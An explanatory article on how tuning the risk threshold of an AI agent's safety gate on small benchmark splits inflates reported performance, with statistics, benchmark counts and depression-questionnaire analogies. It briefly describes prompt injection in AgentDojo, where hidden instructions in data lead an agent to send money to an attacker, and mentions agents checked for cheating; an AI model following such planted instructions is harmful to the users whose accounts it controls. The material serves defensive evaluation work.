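# Overfitting a safety threshold to noise in small agent benchmark splits

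## How a safety threshold is chosen, and why agent splits are small

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails, moving money or editing files. Developers often guard an agent with a gate, a component that scores the risk of what the agent does and steps in when the score reaches a set threshold. A common way to choose the threshold is to try many and keep the best. Suppose a team has 40 recorded runs of its agent, 20 unsafe and 20 safe. It tries every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and finds that 0.62 looks best, catching 17 of the 20 unsafe runs and wrongly stopping 2 of the 20 safe ones. A month later, the team tries the same gate on 200 new runs of the same kind, half of them unsafe. It catches 77 of the 100 unsafe runs and wrongly stops 15 of the 100 safe ones. This is an example of what statisticians call overfitting, because 0.62 looked best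 partly by chance on the first 40 runs and did not suit the new runs as well.

The problem is older than AI agents. Medical researchers face it when they choose a diagnostic test's cut-off using the patients they have, and machine-learning researchers face it when they choose among models by their scores on one validation set. Work on agent safety borrows from both fields. The main difference with agents is that good test runs are scarcer.

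### The gate and its two errors

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks in a simulated environment, such as a mock mailbox or bank account, with a way of checking what the agent did. One run of an agent on one task is called an episode. In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user task might ask the agent to pay a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and the attacker hides the instruction in data that the agent will read. A short program then inspects the mailbox or account to check whether the attacker succeeded, and the result can serve as the episode's label, safe or unsafe.

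A gate doesn't need a threshold if a program can check its rule exactly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can exactly check a cap on daily transfers to one recipient. But for a rule against emailing personal information to strangers, only a fallible judge, typically another model, can estimate whether a text contains personal information. The judge produces a score, and the gate treats the action as a violation when the score is at or above the threshold.

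A gate's false-alarm rate is the share of safe episodes it stops, and its detection rate is the share of unsafe episodes it stops. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. Either rate is of little use alone, since a gate that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate. Agents without a gate show the same tension between blocking unsafe actions and allowing safe ones. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky.

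To compare thresholds, a team needs one number for each. A simple choice is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

U(t) = D(t) − F(t)

Plotting this quantity against the threshold t gives a utility curve. In the example above, the measured utility at t = 0.62 was 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 on the first 40 episodes and 0.77 − 0.15 = 0.62 on the later 200. The measured curve changes in steps, because it moves only when the threshold passes an episode's score. With 40 episodes, the team can get at most 41 different results however many thresholds it tries, and passing an unsafe episode's score changes the utility by 0.05. One unsafe episode that scores 0.61 instead of 0.63 can move the peak. The true curve, measured on unlimited episodes of the same kind, usually has no such jumps.

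Drawing the curve from stored episodes also assumes that blocking one action leaves the agent's later behaviour unchanged. Ray shows that this assumption can fail. If blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, scores from ungated runs may not show the real trade-off. Collecting more ungated episodes would reduce noise but would not fix this problem.

### Development, calibration and test

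A careful team divides its episodes into three splits. It uses the development split to choose the gate's settings, such as which model acts as judge, how to word its instructions, and what the score should measure. Once these settings are fixed, the team uses the calibration split only to set the threshold. It uses the test split only to measure how well the finished gate performs.

The team keeps the splits separate because each choice it makes using a split leaves that split's scores less representative of scores on new episodes. If the team rewords the judge's instructions until the judge handles 40 particular episodes well, the scores on those 40 will no longer resemble scores on new ones, and a threshold set on them will be too high or too low. The team also can't use the calibration episodes for the final figure, because it chose the threshold to suit them.

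METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, broadly follows this practice when it measures agent capability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first choose the agent's tools and control program using a small development set, then move to a separate, larger test set.

Some recent work chooses thresholds in a similar way, using small samples. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn by trial and error, swept pairs of thresholds over 50 successful and 50 failed robot runs, kept the pair that best separated safe from unsafe actions, and left those runs out of the final evaluation. It then shifted both thresholds by 20% either way, and the final success rate changed by less than 9% on each of three tasks. This is decent evidence that the choice did little harm, since neighbouring values worked about as well. But it doesn't show how much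 those 100 runs overstated the thresholds' ability to separate safe from unsafe actions.

The gate in *MLE-World* (2026) skips machine-learning experiments whose outcome a model can predict with confidence. It is meant to save computing time rather than prevent harm. The researchers used 1,700 held-out records to propose thresholds, then compared only three pairs on 17 tasks with a single random seed, "to limit compute". A choice among three candidates is less likely to reflect chance than a choice among 99, though 17 tasks are few. The paper also cautions that the held-out records do not fully match the scores that arise during an agent's search. Adding more held-out records would not remove this mismatch, because the two kinds of data differ.

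### Sampling noise and confidence intervals

Sampling noise is the variation in a measured rate that comes from which episodes happen to be in the split. Suppose a gate has a fixed threshold and a true detection rate of 80%. On 20 independent unsafe episodes, it will catch 16 on average. But about 7% of the time it will catch 19 or 20, for a measured rate of at least 95%, and about 9% of the time it will catch 13 or fewer, for a measured rate of at most 65%.

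A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If we drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A standard formula (Wilson's) gives a range of roughly 58% to 92% for 16 catches out of 20, and 74% to 85% for 160 out of 200. Ten times as many episodes make the range about a third as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes.

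Both ranges are valid only if the team fixed the threshold before seeing the results. They do not apply to the best of 99 thresholds tried on the same episodes, because noise tends to inflate the winner's score. The episodes must also be independent, and rerunning the agent on the same task does not replace testing it on a new one.

### Optimism and regret

Selection can do two kinds of damage. Write M(t) for the measured score of a threshold on the development split and T(t) for its true score. Let s be the threshold the team selects and b the one that is truly best among those available. Then:

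- optimism = M(s) − T(s), the amount by which the reported figure is too high;
- regret = T(b) − T(s), the amount of real performance lost by selecting s instead of b.

Optimism and regret can each occur without the other. Suppose two thresholds both have a true score of 0.60, but noise makes one measure 0.70 on the development split and the other 0.55. The team picks the first and reports a score that is 0.10 too high, but the other threshold would have been no better. A flat utility curve produces this kind of case. Now suppose the best threshold has a true score of 0.70 but measures 0.55, while a poorer one measures exactly its true score of 0.60. The team picks the poorer one and reports its score accurately, but that score is 0.10 below what the best threshold would have achieved.

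Averaged over many possible development splits, though, optimism is at least as large as regret. Subtracting regret from optimism leaves M(s) − T(b). Since the team chose s for its high measured score, M(s) is never below M(b), and M(b) averages out to T(b) when the episodes are a fair sample. So the difference cannot be negative on average. A badly inflated score therefore does not prove that the threshold was badly chosen. In the opening example, the optimism estimated from the later episodes is about 0.13, but the regret is unknown because nobody tried the other thresholds on those episodes.

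*PACE* (2026) tested a greedy selection rule on agents that edit themselves. The rule accepted any edit that appeared to raise the agent's score on a noisy development estimate. It accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run on average, and a recheck with the model's randomness turned off classified 72% to 100% of them as false gains. Accuracy on held-out tasks fell by 4.9 points for the smallest agent, which used a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The 3-billion-parameter agent had no net loss in accuracy, although every edit it accepted was a false gain. The experiment selected edits rather than thresholds, but choosing a threshold by its score on a noisy split has the same weakness.

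### Why there are so few episodes

A larger split would help, but the first obstacle is the time and money needed to run and write the tasks. METR runs each task in its test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, including the time staff spend dealing with breakdowns and checking for cheating. Writing the tasks is slow too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe manual authoring as expensive and instead built an automated pipeline for *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act. It has 263 pairs of tasks spread across eight kinds of situation, with only 30 to 39 pairs in each.

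Unsafe episodes are scarcer still, and the better an agent resists attack, the fewer failures a team has for tuning its gate. Debenedetti and colleagues report that their attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and that defences such as an added attack detector reduced this to 8%. AgentDojo began with 629 security cases. At 8%, one pass through all of them yields about 50 successful attacks, or about 17 each for development, calibration and test.

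Even the 629 flatters the benchmark. Within each environment, Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection goals | Security cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A gate that fails to recognise one Workspace goal may therefore fail in up to 40 cases at once. As a rough correction, if m cases share a goal and their results have correlation r, then n cases carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. AgentDojo has about 23 cases per goal, so even a modest correlation of 0.2, assumed here for illustration, would shrink 629 cases to the equivalent of about 115. The correction does not account for the user tasks, which also repeat. Studies that use only part of the benchmark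 have fewer cases. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), for example, concentrates on the banking suite, which has 16 user tasks and 9 injection goals.

The total has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Some of the growth comes from Workspace goals that the original project adopted from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified version listed in the US government's data catalogue. Because each new Workspace goal adds 40 cases, the total grows far faster than the number of distinct attacks. Seven new goals would be enough to raise the total from 629 to 909.

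Newer benchmarks create related tasks on purpose. AgentBoundary's 4,000 tasks come in families of four that share a workflow but differ in how risky the request looks and whether it is permitted. AgentAbstain uses pairs of tasks that differ by a single change. These designs make it easier to compare an agent's behaviour on safe and unsafe versions of the same job. Pairing can also reduce noise in the difference between detection and false-alarm rates, since a quirk of the shared setting may affect both. However, a team should keep each family on one side of a split and count families, rather than tasks, when judging how much evidence it has.

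METR's suite of software and research tasks has a respectable number of tasks but few long ones. The version released in January (METR, 2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a skilled person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of those 31. Only 5 of the 228 take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The tasks also fall into about 80 families of similar ones, and METR resamples families, then tasks, then attempts to calculate its intervals, as it explains in a March note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). These intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. The counts describe the suite in the first half of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, adds much longer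 tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains why very easy tasks contribute little to METR's estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take a person under four minutes, but its halfway point is hours away, so those results contribute almost nothing to locating it. Choosing a safety threshold involves a similar problem. An episode that the judge scores at 0.02 or 0.99 counts towards the error rates but does little to show whether the gate should act at 0.55 or 0.62. Only episodes with scores in between can show that, and a split of 40 may contain three or four of them.

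## A gate tuned on 60 episodes: a worked example

The gate and episodes in this section are invented, so we can set the true error rates ourselves and calculate how far a small development split is likely to mislead us.

Suppose a team has 60 development episodes, 20 unsafe and 40 safe, and a gate that gives each episode a risk score between 0 and 1. The team measures utility as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Medical researchers judge diagnostic tests by the same quantity, written as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where sensitivity is the detection rate and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* defines the index as the maximum of this quantity over all cut-offs.

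### A curve made of steps

As in the opening example, measured utility changes only when the threshold passes an episode's score. Lowering the threshold past an unsafe episode raises utility by 1/20, or 0.05, and lowering it past a safe one reduces utility by 1/40, or 0.025. Part of the curve might look like this:

| Threshold | Unsafe caught | Safe stopped | Measured utility |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
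| 0.70 | 15 of 20 | 3 of 40 | 0.675 |
| 0.68 | 16 of 20 | 3 of 40 | 0.725 |
| 0.66 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 0.700 |
| 0.63 | 17 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 0.750 |
| 0.61 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 40 | 0.725 |
| 0.58 | 17 of 20 | 6 of 40 | 0.700 |
| 0.56 | 18 of 20 | 6 of 40 | 0.750 |

Thresholds of 0.63 and 0.56 tie for the best score. If one unsafe episode had scored 0.60 instead of 0.63, only the 0.56 threshold would have had the best score.

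### The noise in a single threshold

Take a threshold with a true detection rate of 80% and a true false-alarm rate of 10%, so that its true utility is 0.70. When a rate p comes from n independent episodes, its variance is p(1 − p)/n. The unsafe and safe episodes are separate samples, so their variances add:

SE(U) = √(0.80 × 0.20/20 + 0.10 × 0.90/40) = √(0.00800 + 0.00225) ≈ 0.10

This standard error is the typical distance between measured and true utility. In about a third of development splits, the team would measure a utility below 0.60 or above 0.80, even if it tried only this threshold.

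Most of the variance comes from the 20 unsafe episodes. Doubling the number of safe episodes to 80 would reduce the standard error only to 0.096, while doubling the unsafe ones to 40 would reduce it to 0.079.

### Choosing between two thresholds

Suppose the team also considers a lower threshold, which catches 90% of unsafe episodes and stops 20% of safe ones. Its true utility is also 0.70, so neither choice is wrong by the team's own measure, and any error in the reported score is overestimation.

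The two thresholds treat most episodes identically. They disagree only about episodes whose scores lie between them, which on average means 2 of the 20 unsafe episodes and 4 of the 40 safe ones. An unsafe episode has a 10% chance of falling in this gap, and so does a safe one. The standard deviation of the measured difference in utility is therefore:

σ = √(0.10 × 0.90/20 + 0.10 × 0.90/40) = √0.00675 ≈ 0.082

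If the team had tested each threshold on its own set of 60 episodes, the figure would have been about 0.137. Using the same episodes for both thresholds removes much of the noise from the comparison.

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the distance between them. Over many splits the average is 0.70, so the optimism is half the expected distance. If the difference is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ = 0.082, the expected distance is σ√(2/π), and half of that is σ/√(2π) = 0.082/2.507, or about 0.033. Using the exact probabilities instead of the normal approximation gives 0.032.

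A team that keeps the threshold with the higher measured utility will therefore report a utility of about 0.73 on average, when the true value is 0.70. The thresholds tie exactly in roughly one split in eight, and in the rest the difference between them is due to chance.

With 600 episodes in the same proportions, σ falls to 0.026 and the optimism to 0.010. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves more generally that when several equally good candidates are compared on the same data, the expected inflation of the winner's average score shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so ten times the data cuts it by a factor of about 3.2.

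### Trying many thresholds

More candidates give chance more opportunities to produce a high score. If K equally good candidates had independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's expected inflation would be the standard error of one score multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal variables:

| Candidates (K) | Expected maximum | Inflation, 60 episodes | Inflation, 600 episodes |
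|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.104 | 0.033 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.179 | 0.057 |

The figures in the table are upper bounds for thresholds on one gate. The calculation for two thresholds gave 0.033, below the table's 0.057, because the thresholds shared most of their episodes. If the split contains unusually easy unsafe episodes, every threshold benefits, so none gains an advantage over the others.

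The same thing happens with longer runs of thresholds. Suppose four consecutive thresholds have detection rates of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% and false-alarm rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, so that all four have a true utility of 0.70. Each move to the next threshold adds a random step to the measured utility, so the scores form a random walk. Frank Spitzer's formula gives the expected height of the walk's peak above its starting point. The standard deviations after one, two and three steps are 0.082, 0.110 and 0.125, so the inflation is (0.082 + 0.110/2 + 0.125/3)/2.507, or about 0.07. The ceiling for four candidates is 0.10. Trying every possible threshold between the first and the last would raise the inflation only to about 0.10, because a finer grid reuses the same few episodes.

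Differences in true utility also keep the optimism below the ceiling. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, and it is often smaller when some candidates are truly better. The ceiling is more realistic for separate gates that make unrelated mistakes, or for a team that keeps testing new wordings of the judge's instructions on the same split.

### When noise changes the choice

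So far the candidates have been equally good. Suppose instead that one threshold is better than another by a true gap g, and keep σ, the standard deviation of their measured difference, at 0.082. Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Then the team picks the worse threshold with probability Φ(−g/σ), and on average:

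- optimism = σφ(g/σ);
- regret = gΦ(−g/σ).

| True gap | Chance of picking the worse one | Optimism | Regret |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | neither is worse | 0.033 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 27% | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 0.20 | 0.7% | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Where the true curve is flat and the gap is near zero, noise determines which threshold the team picks. The choice barely affects the true score, but the reported score is too high. If the curve has a sharp peak, the team usually finds it and this optimism nearly disappears, though a rare mistake lowers the true score substantially. Average regret is greatest between these extremes, peaking at about 0.17σ, or 0.014 here, when the gap is about three quarters of σ.

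These averages are small compared with the standard error of 0.10, so with 60 episodes, sampling error will often distort the reported utility more than selection does. But sampling error is as likely to make a gate look worse as better, whereas selection raises the reported score on average.

Statisticians face the same problem when choosing among predictive models. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, call optimism selection-induced bias, and refer to overfitting in selection when the regret is large enough to matter. They treat the bias as negligible when it is small compared with the standard error of the estimate. In the example with two equal thresholds, the bias is about a third of the standard error.

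McLatchie and Vehtari credit Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot's 2010 work with showing both the danger of this bias and its limits. The bias can be negligible when one model is much better than the rest. It can also be negligible when the models are sufficiently regularised, meaning the fitting method limits extreme fits, even if the risk of picking the wrong model isn't small.

The risk of overfitting also depends on how many candidates are compared. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, tested methods for choosing a model's input variables, a search that can involve a very large number of combinations. When data were scarce, picking the combination with the best cross-validation score, an estimate from data held out in turn, could lead to a model far from the best, and it substantially inflated that model's score. Using cross-validation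 only to decide how many variables to include caused much less overfitting, because it involved far fewer comparisons. Tuning a single threshold on a single gate is a mild case by comparison, but the danger grows when a team tunes the threshold together with the judge model, its instructions and the definition of the score.

### Two real sweeps with plateaus

Published threshold sweeps for agent gates can be flat for reasons that have little to do with noise. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that inspects an agent's plan before any tool runs. Fixed rules check for problems such as missing permissions, and a trained model adds a risk score. The gate then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or returns it for revision. If exactly one critical rule has fired, a threshold on the risk score determines whether the gate blocks the plan or asks for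 confirmation. If no rule has fired, a separate threshold determines whether the gate asks for confirmation based on the score alone.

Hossain and colleagues chose these thresholds using 63 validation plans. They report that the share of unsafe plans caught was 94.2% at every setting in the grid, because the rules had already decided which plans to stop. In the worked example's terms, no unsafe plan lay between any two settings, so σ was zero for the detection rate. Choosing a threshold could not inflate that rate, though the 94.2% still has sampling error.

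The thresholds did affect how often the gate picked the right one of its four responses. It chose correctly for 65.1% of test plans with the pair that did best on the validation plans (0.30 and 0.10), and for 66.7% with the paper's default pair (0.75 and 0.70). Hossain and colleagues take this as confirmation that no test data leaked into the choice of thresholds. A single plan may separate the two results, which match 41 and 42 correct plans out of 63, so the gap is weak evidence for that claim.

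The paper's splits add up to 491 plans (300 training, 63 validation and 128 test), but the benchmark contains only 428. The excess is exactly 63, the size of the validation split, which suggests that the validation plans are also counted in another split. If they are among the test plans, the test scores are not independent of the threshold choice.

The plateaus in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) have a different cause. Their gate estimates whether an agent could undo an action such as changing a flight booking, and refuses actions that score below 0.80. A lower score means more risk, the reverse of the worked example. Each step needed to undo the action gets a score from a table that a person wrote in advance, and the whole action gets the lowest of these scores. As a result, the 979 approved plans that Kang and colleagues examined had only four different scores: 0.81, 0.855, 0.99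 and 1.

In a separate run with 996 logged decisions, they counted how often at least one proposed action would pass each threshold:

| Threshold | All decisions | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 36.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 70.7% | 36.6% | 100% | 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 62.0% | 17.6% | 100% | 98.7% |
| 0.90 | 50.6% | 17.6% | 48.9% | 98.7% |
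| 0.95 | 50.6% | 17.6% | 48.9% | 98.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 changes nothing, and more episodes of the same kind wouldn't alter that if the scores remained this coarse. The drops between plateaus are large. For example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cuts the airline share by more than half. A team tuning this gate has only a handful of distinct settings, which limits the optimistic bias from tuning but prevents small adjustments.

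Kang and colleagues' curve measures how many decisions survive, not which threshold prevents the most harm or lets the agent finish the most tasks. Both sweeps have real plateaus, but neither shows how far the chosen threshold would move if the team drew another development split.

### Why the best threshold settles slowly

As the development split grows, the threshold with the highest measured utility usually moves towards the truly best one, but slowly. In *Cube Root Asymptotics*, Kim and Pollard (1990) proved a general theorem about estimates found by maximising or minimising a quantity computed from data. When that quantity changes in jumps, as measured utility does, the error in the location of the maximum often shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, rather than with the square root as it does for averages and most other familiar estimates.

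The cube root comes from how the loss in utility and the measurement noise grow with distance from the best threshold. Suppose the true curve is smooth with a single rounded peak. Because the curve is nearly level at its top, a threshold a small distance h from the best one loses true utility roughly in proportion to h². The noise in the measured difference comes only from episodes that score between the two thresholds. Their share of the split is proportional to h, so with n episodes the noise is roughly proportional to √(h/n). The noise can exceed the loss until h² is about as large as √(h/n), which happens when h is proportional to 1/n^(1/3).

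Suppose the team instead fixes a false-alarm rate by setting the threshold at the quantile where 10% of safe episodes score above it. The measured share of safe episodes above any given score has an error proportional to 1/√n. Near the 10% point, the true share changes steadily with the score, so a small error in the share produces a proportionally small error in the threshold. The threshold's error therefore also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided the scores are not too sparse at that point. Halving this error takes four times as many episodes, compared with eight times for the utility-maximising threshold.

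To put numbers on this, suppose that safe scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that unsafe scores follow the same curve shifted up by 2.12. One threshold on this gate catches 80% of unsafe episodes and stops 10% of safe ones, as in the worked example, although the best threshold is slightly lower. Large-sample formulas, which are only rough for 60 episodes, give these typical errors:

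| Way of setting the threshold | 60 episodes | 600 episodes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest measured utility | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 10% of safe episodes above it | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Average regret falls faster than the error in the threshold because the loss near a rounded peak grows with h². Regret drops from about 0.03 with 60 episodes to about 0.006 with 600, so the slow rate is less harmful than it sounds. But the threshold itself remains unstable, so two teams with equally good data may publish quite different values for the same gate.

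The cube-root rate also depends on the shape of the curve. If the true curve is completely flat, no single threshold is best. If the gate produces only a few distinct scores, as Kang and colleagues' gate does, the team is choosing among a few levels, and the argument about small distances no longer applies.

### Smoothing and resampling the curve

Since the jumps slow the search down, one remedy is to smooth them out before looking for the peak. Hsieh and Turnbull (1996), in *Nonparametric Methods for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, studied two ways of finding the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. One uses the raw data, and the other spreads each observation over nearby scores with a kernel, a small bell-shaped weighting curve. A team could smooth its 60 episodes in the same way, so that an unsafe episode at 0.63 also counts a little towards the curve at 0.60 and 0.66.

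Smoothing requires choosing a method and its settings, and these choices can change the cut-off. The documentation for cutpointr, a package for the statistics language R, describes several methods and warns that there are no reliable rules for picking the best smoothing settings in one of them, local regression. Its example data include 392 women, 27 of whom had attempted suicide, with scores from a screening questionnaire. Two methods that maximise the same quantity gave different cut-offs on these data. A method that assumes normally distributed scores gave a cut-off of 2.48, which detected 81% of the women who had attempted suicide and gave false alarms for 10% of the others. A kernel method gave 1.18, with 93% detection and 12% false alarms.

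Estimates can be somewhat optimistic even when the model of the scores is well chosen. *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point* (2020) proposes an estimate that assumes a mathematical relationship between the two groups' score distributions. In one set of simulations with 50 people in each group, its estimate of the maximum was 4.3% too high on average. With 200 in each group, it was 0.7% too high.

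Another remedy is a bootstrap, in which the team draws 60 episodes at random from its own 60, allowing repeats, and finds the best threshold for the new sample. It repeats this several hundred times and uses the average of the resulting thresholds. The cutpointr documentation recommends this method because it has no smoothing settings to tune. Averaging reduces the influence of any one episode, such as the unsafe one at 0.63. Piironen and Vehtari's results support the general idea, since averaging many models' predictions generally worked better in their tests than selecting one model.

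Smoothing or averaging the threshold adds no information about unsafe behaviour, because the result still depends on the same 20 unsafe episodes. Utility measured on those episodes can still overestimate its true utility.

The bootstrap can also show how unstable a threshold is. *Beyond Modified Transudates*, a study of a blood analyser's test for a viral disease in cats, fixed its cut-off at 7.54 in advance. The best cut-off in the new data was 6.30, but it gave the same sensitivity and specificity, so performance did not change between the two values. Across 3,000 bootstrap samples, half of the best cut-offs fell between 6.17 and 6.36, but the middle 95% ranged from 3.62 to 17.42. Reporting only the narrower range would have made the cut-off look more stable than it was.

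A range like this is a useful warning, but it is not a reliable confidence interval for the best threshold. Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, explain why the ordinary bootstrap fails for estimates that improve at the cube-root rate. The bootstrap treats the measured staircase as the true curve, but the true curve is smooth and rounded at its peak, while the staircase is jagged there. As a result, even with more data, the resampled peaks do not scatter around the measured peak the way measured peaks scatter around the true one.

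They solve this by replacing the average shape of the resampled curve with a smooth peak whose curvature they estimate from the data. In *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator*, Patra, Seijo and Sen (2011) instead draw the new samples from a smoothed model of the data. In their simulations of a related estimation problem, this method outperformed the other bootstrap schemes they tried, including one that draws samples smaller than the original.

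## Cut-offs for depression questionnaires: the error measured against a known population

A team with a real gate doesn't know the gate's true error rates, so it can't tell how far its chosen threshold is from the best one. Researchers who study depression questionnaires got around this problem by pooling the participants of dozens of studies and treating the pool as the whole population. They calculated the best cut-off and its accuracy in the full pool, drew thousands of small samples from it, and compared each sample's result with those known values.

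Setting a questionnaire cut-off is much like tuning a gate. The answers add up to a score, and a clinician follows up anyone who scores at or above the cut-off. A diagnostic interview provides the label, depressed or not. Researchers usually pick the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the same utility as in the worked example.

Accuracy studies of depression questionnaires also tend to have few positive cases. *Sample size and precision of estimates in studies of depression screening tool* (Nassar, Levis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 106 accuracy studies published between 2018 and 2021. The median number of participants was 243, and the median number with depression was 37. Only 12 studies described a workable sample size calculation. In 58 of the 103 studies where a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was available or could be calculated, the interval was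 at least 21 percentage points wide.

### Simulations with invented scores

The earliest estimates of the error came from computer simulations. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated a test whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. When they chose the best cut-off in each sample, both estimates were about 90% in samples of 40 people and about 86% in samples of 200.

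The true utility was 0.68, but the estimate was about 0.80 at the smaller sample size and 0.72 at the larger. Using a sample five times as large cut the error from 0.12 to 0.04, about a third of its original size. The square-root rule for equally good candidates predicts a cut to a little under half. The error probably fell faster because the cut-offs were not equally good, and a larger sample rules out more of the poor ones.

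Bhandari (2020), in a master's thesis at McGill University, objected that the accuracy of such simulations depends on how realistic their assumed score distributions are. Drawing samples from real participants avoids that assumption, provided the pool is large enough. Leeflang and colleagues' results weaken the objection, since the shape of the distribution had little effect on the bias when they held the sample size constant.

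### Small samples from 13,255 women

The Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale is a ten-question form for women who are pregnant or have recently given birth, with scores from 0 to 30. Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021) pooled 49 studies of it in *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*. Of the 13,255 participants, 1,625 had major depression. The best cut-off in the pool was 11, with a sensitivity of 78.7% and a specificity of 83.4%.

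The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, allowing the same person to appear more than once. In each sample they found the cut-off with the highest utility, and they took the higher cut-off when two tied. The errors below are in percentage points, averaged over the 1,000 samples:

| Participants | Average number with depression | Range of best cut-offs | Samples where 11 was best | Error in sensitivity | Error in specificity |
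|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 12 | 5 to 17 | 30% | +6.5 | −1.3 |
| 200 | 25 | 6 to 16 | 35% | +4.2 | −1.1 |
| 500 | 61 | 6 to 14 | 53% | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 123 | 8 to 13 | 71% | +1.4 | −1.0 |

Adding the two errors gives the error in utility, which falls from 5.2 points with 100 participants to 0.4 with 1,000. These figures understate optimism as defined earlier, because Bhandari and colleagues compared each sample's measured accuracy with the pool's accuracy at a cut-off of 11, not at the cut-off the sample favoured. Subtracting the pool's accuracy at 11 gives optimism minus regret, which is less than optimism whenever the sample's cut-off was truly worse than 11.

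The averages also hide large errors in both directions. Among samples of 100 where the best cut-off was between 5 and 8, measured sensitivity was 16.0 points above the pool's value and specificity 19.6 points below it. Where the best cut-off was between 14 and 17, sensitivity was 6.3 points too low and specificity 10.7 points too high. Much of this is a real effect of moving the cut-off, since a lower one catches more women with depression and raises more false alarms. But a clinic relying on one small study could end up at either extreme without knowing it.

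### The same experiment with the PHQ-9

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) has nine questions and is scored from 0 to 27. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 44,503 participants from 100 studies, 4,541 of whom had major depression. They used the same four sample sizes and the same rule, but broke ties at random. The best cut-off in this pool was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

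With 100 participants, the best cut-off ranged from 2 to 21. It was exactly 8, the correct value, in 17% of samples, and between 7 and 9 in 45%. With 1,000 participants, it ranged from 5 to 11, was exactly 8 in 33% of samples, and was between 7 and 9 in 79%. So even the largest samples usually gave the wrong cut-off, though most were within a point of the correct one. We would expect this if 7 and 9 were nearly as good as 8.

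As with the Edinburgh scale, nearly all the bias was in sensitivity, which was 6.4 points too high on average with 100 participants. Specificity stayed within one point of the true value at every sample size. One reason is that a sample of 100 has only about ten people with depression, so each of them changes sensitivity by about 10 points, while each of the other 90 changes specificity by about 1.1. Suppose lowering the cut-off by a point catches one more person with depression and raises five more false alarms. Measured utility rises by 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 points, so a single person's score lowers the chosen cut-off.

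Levis and colleagues also point to the distribution of scores. Participants with depression had a mean score of 13, with scores spread widely around it, while most of those without depression scored near the bottom of the scale, with a median of 3. Moving the cut-off within the middle of the scale can therefore raise measured sensitivity a lot while lowering specificity only a little.

The reported sensitivity was too high on average even in the samples where the best cut-off was 8, which was the right cut-off and so caused no regret. A cut-off is more likely to come out best in samples where the people with depression happen to score above it.

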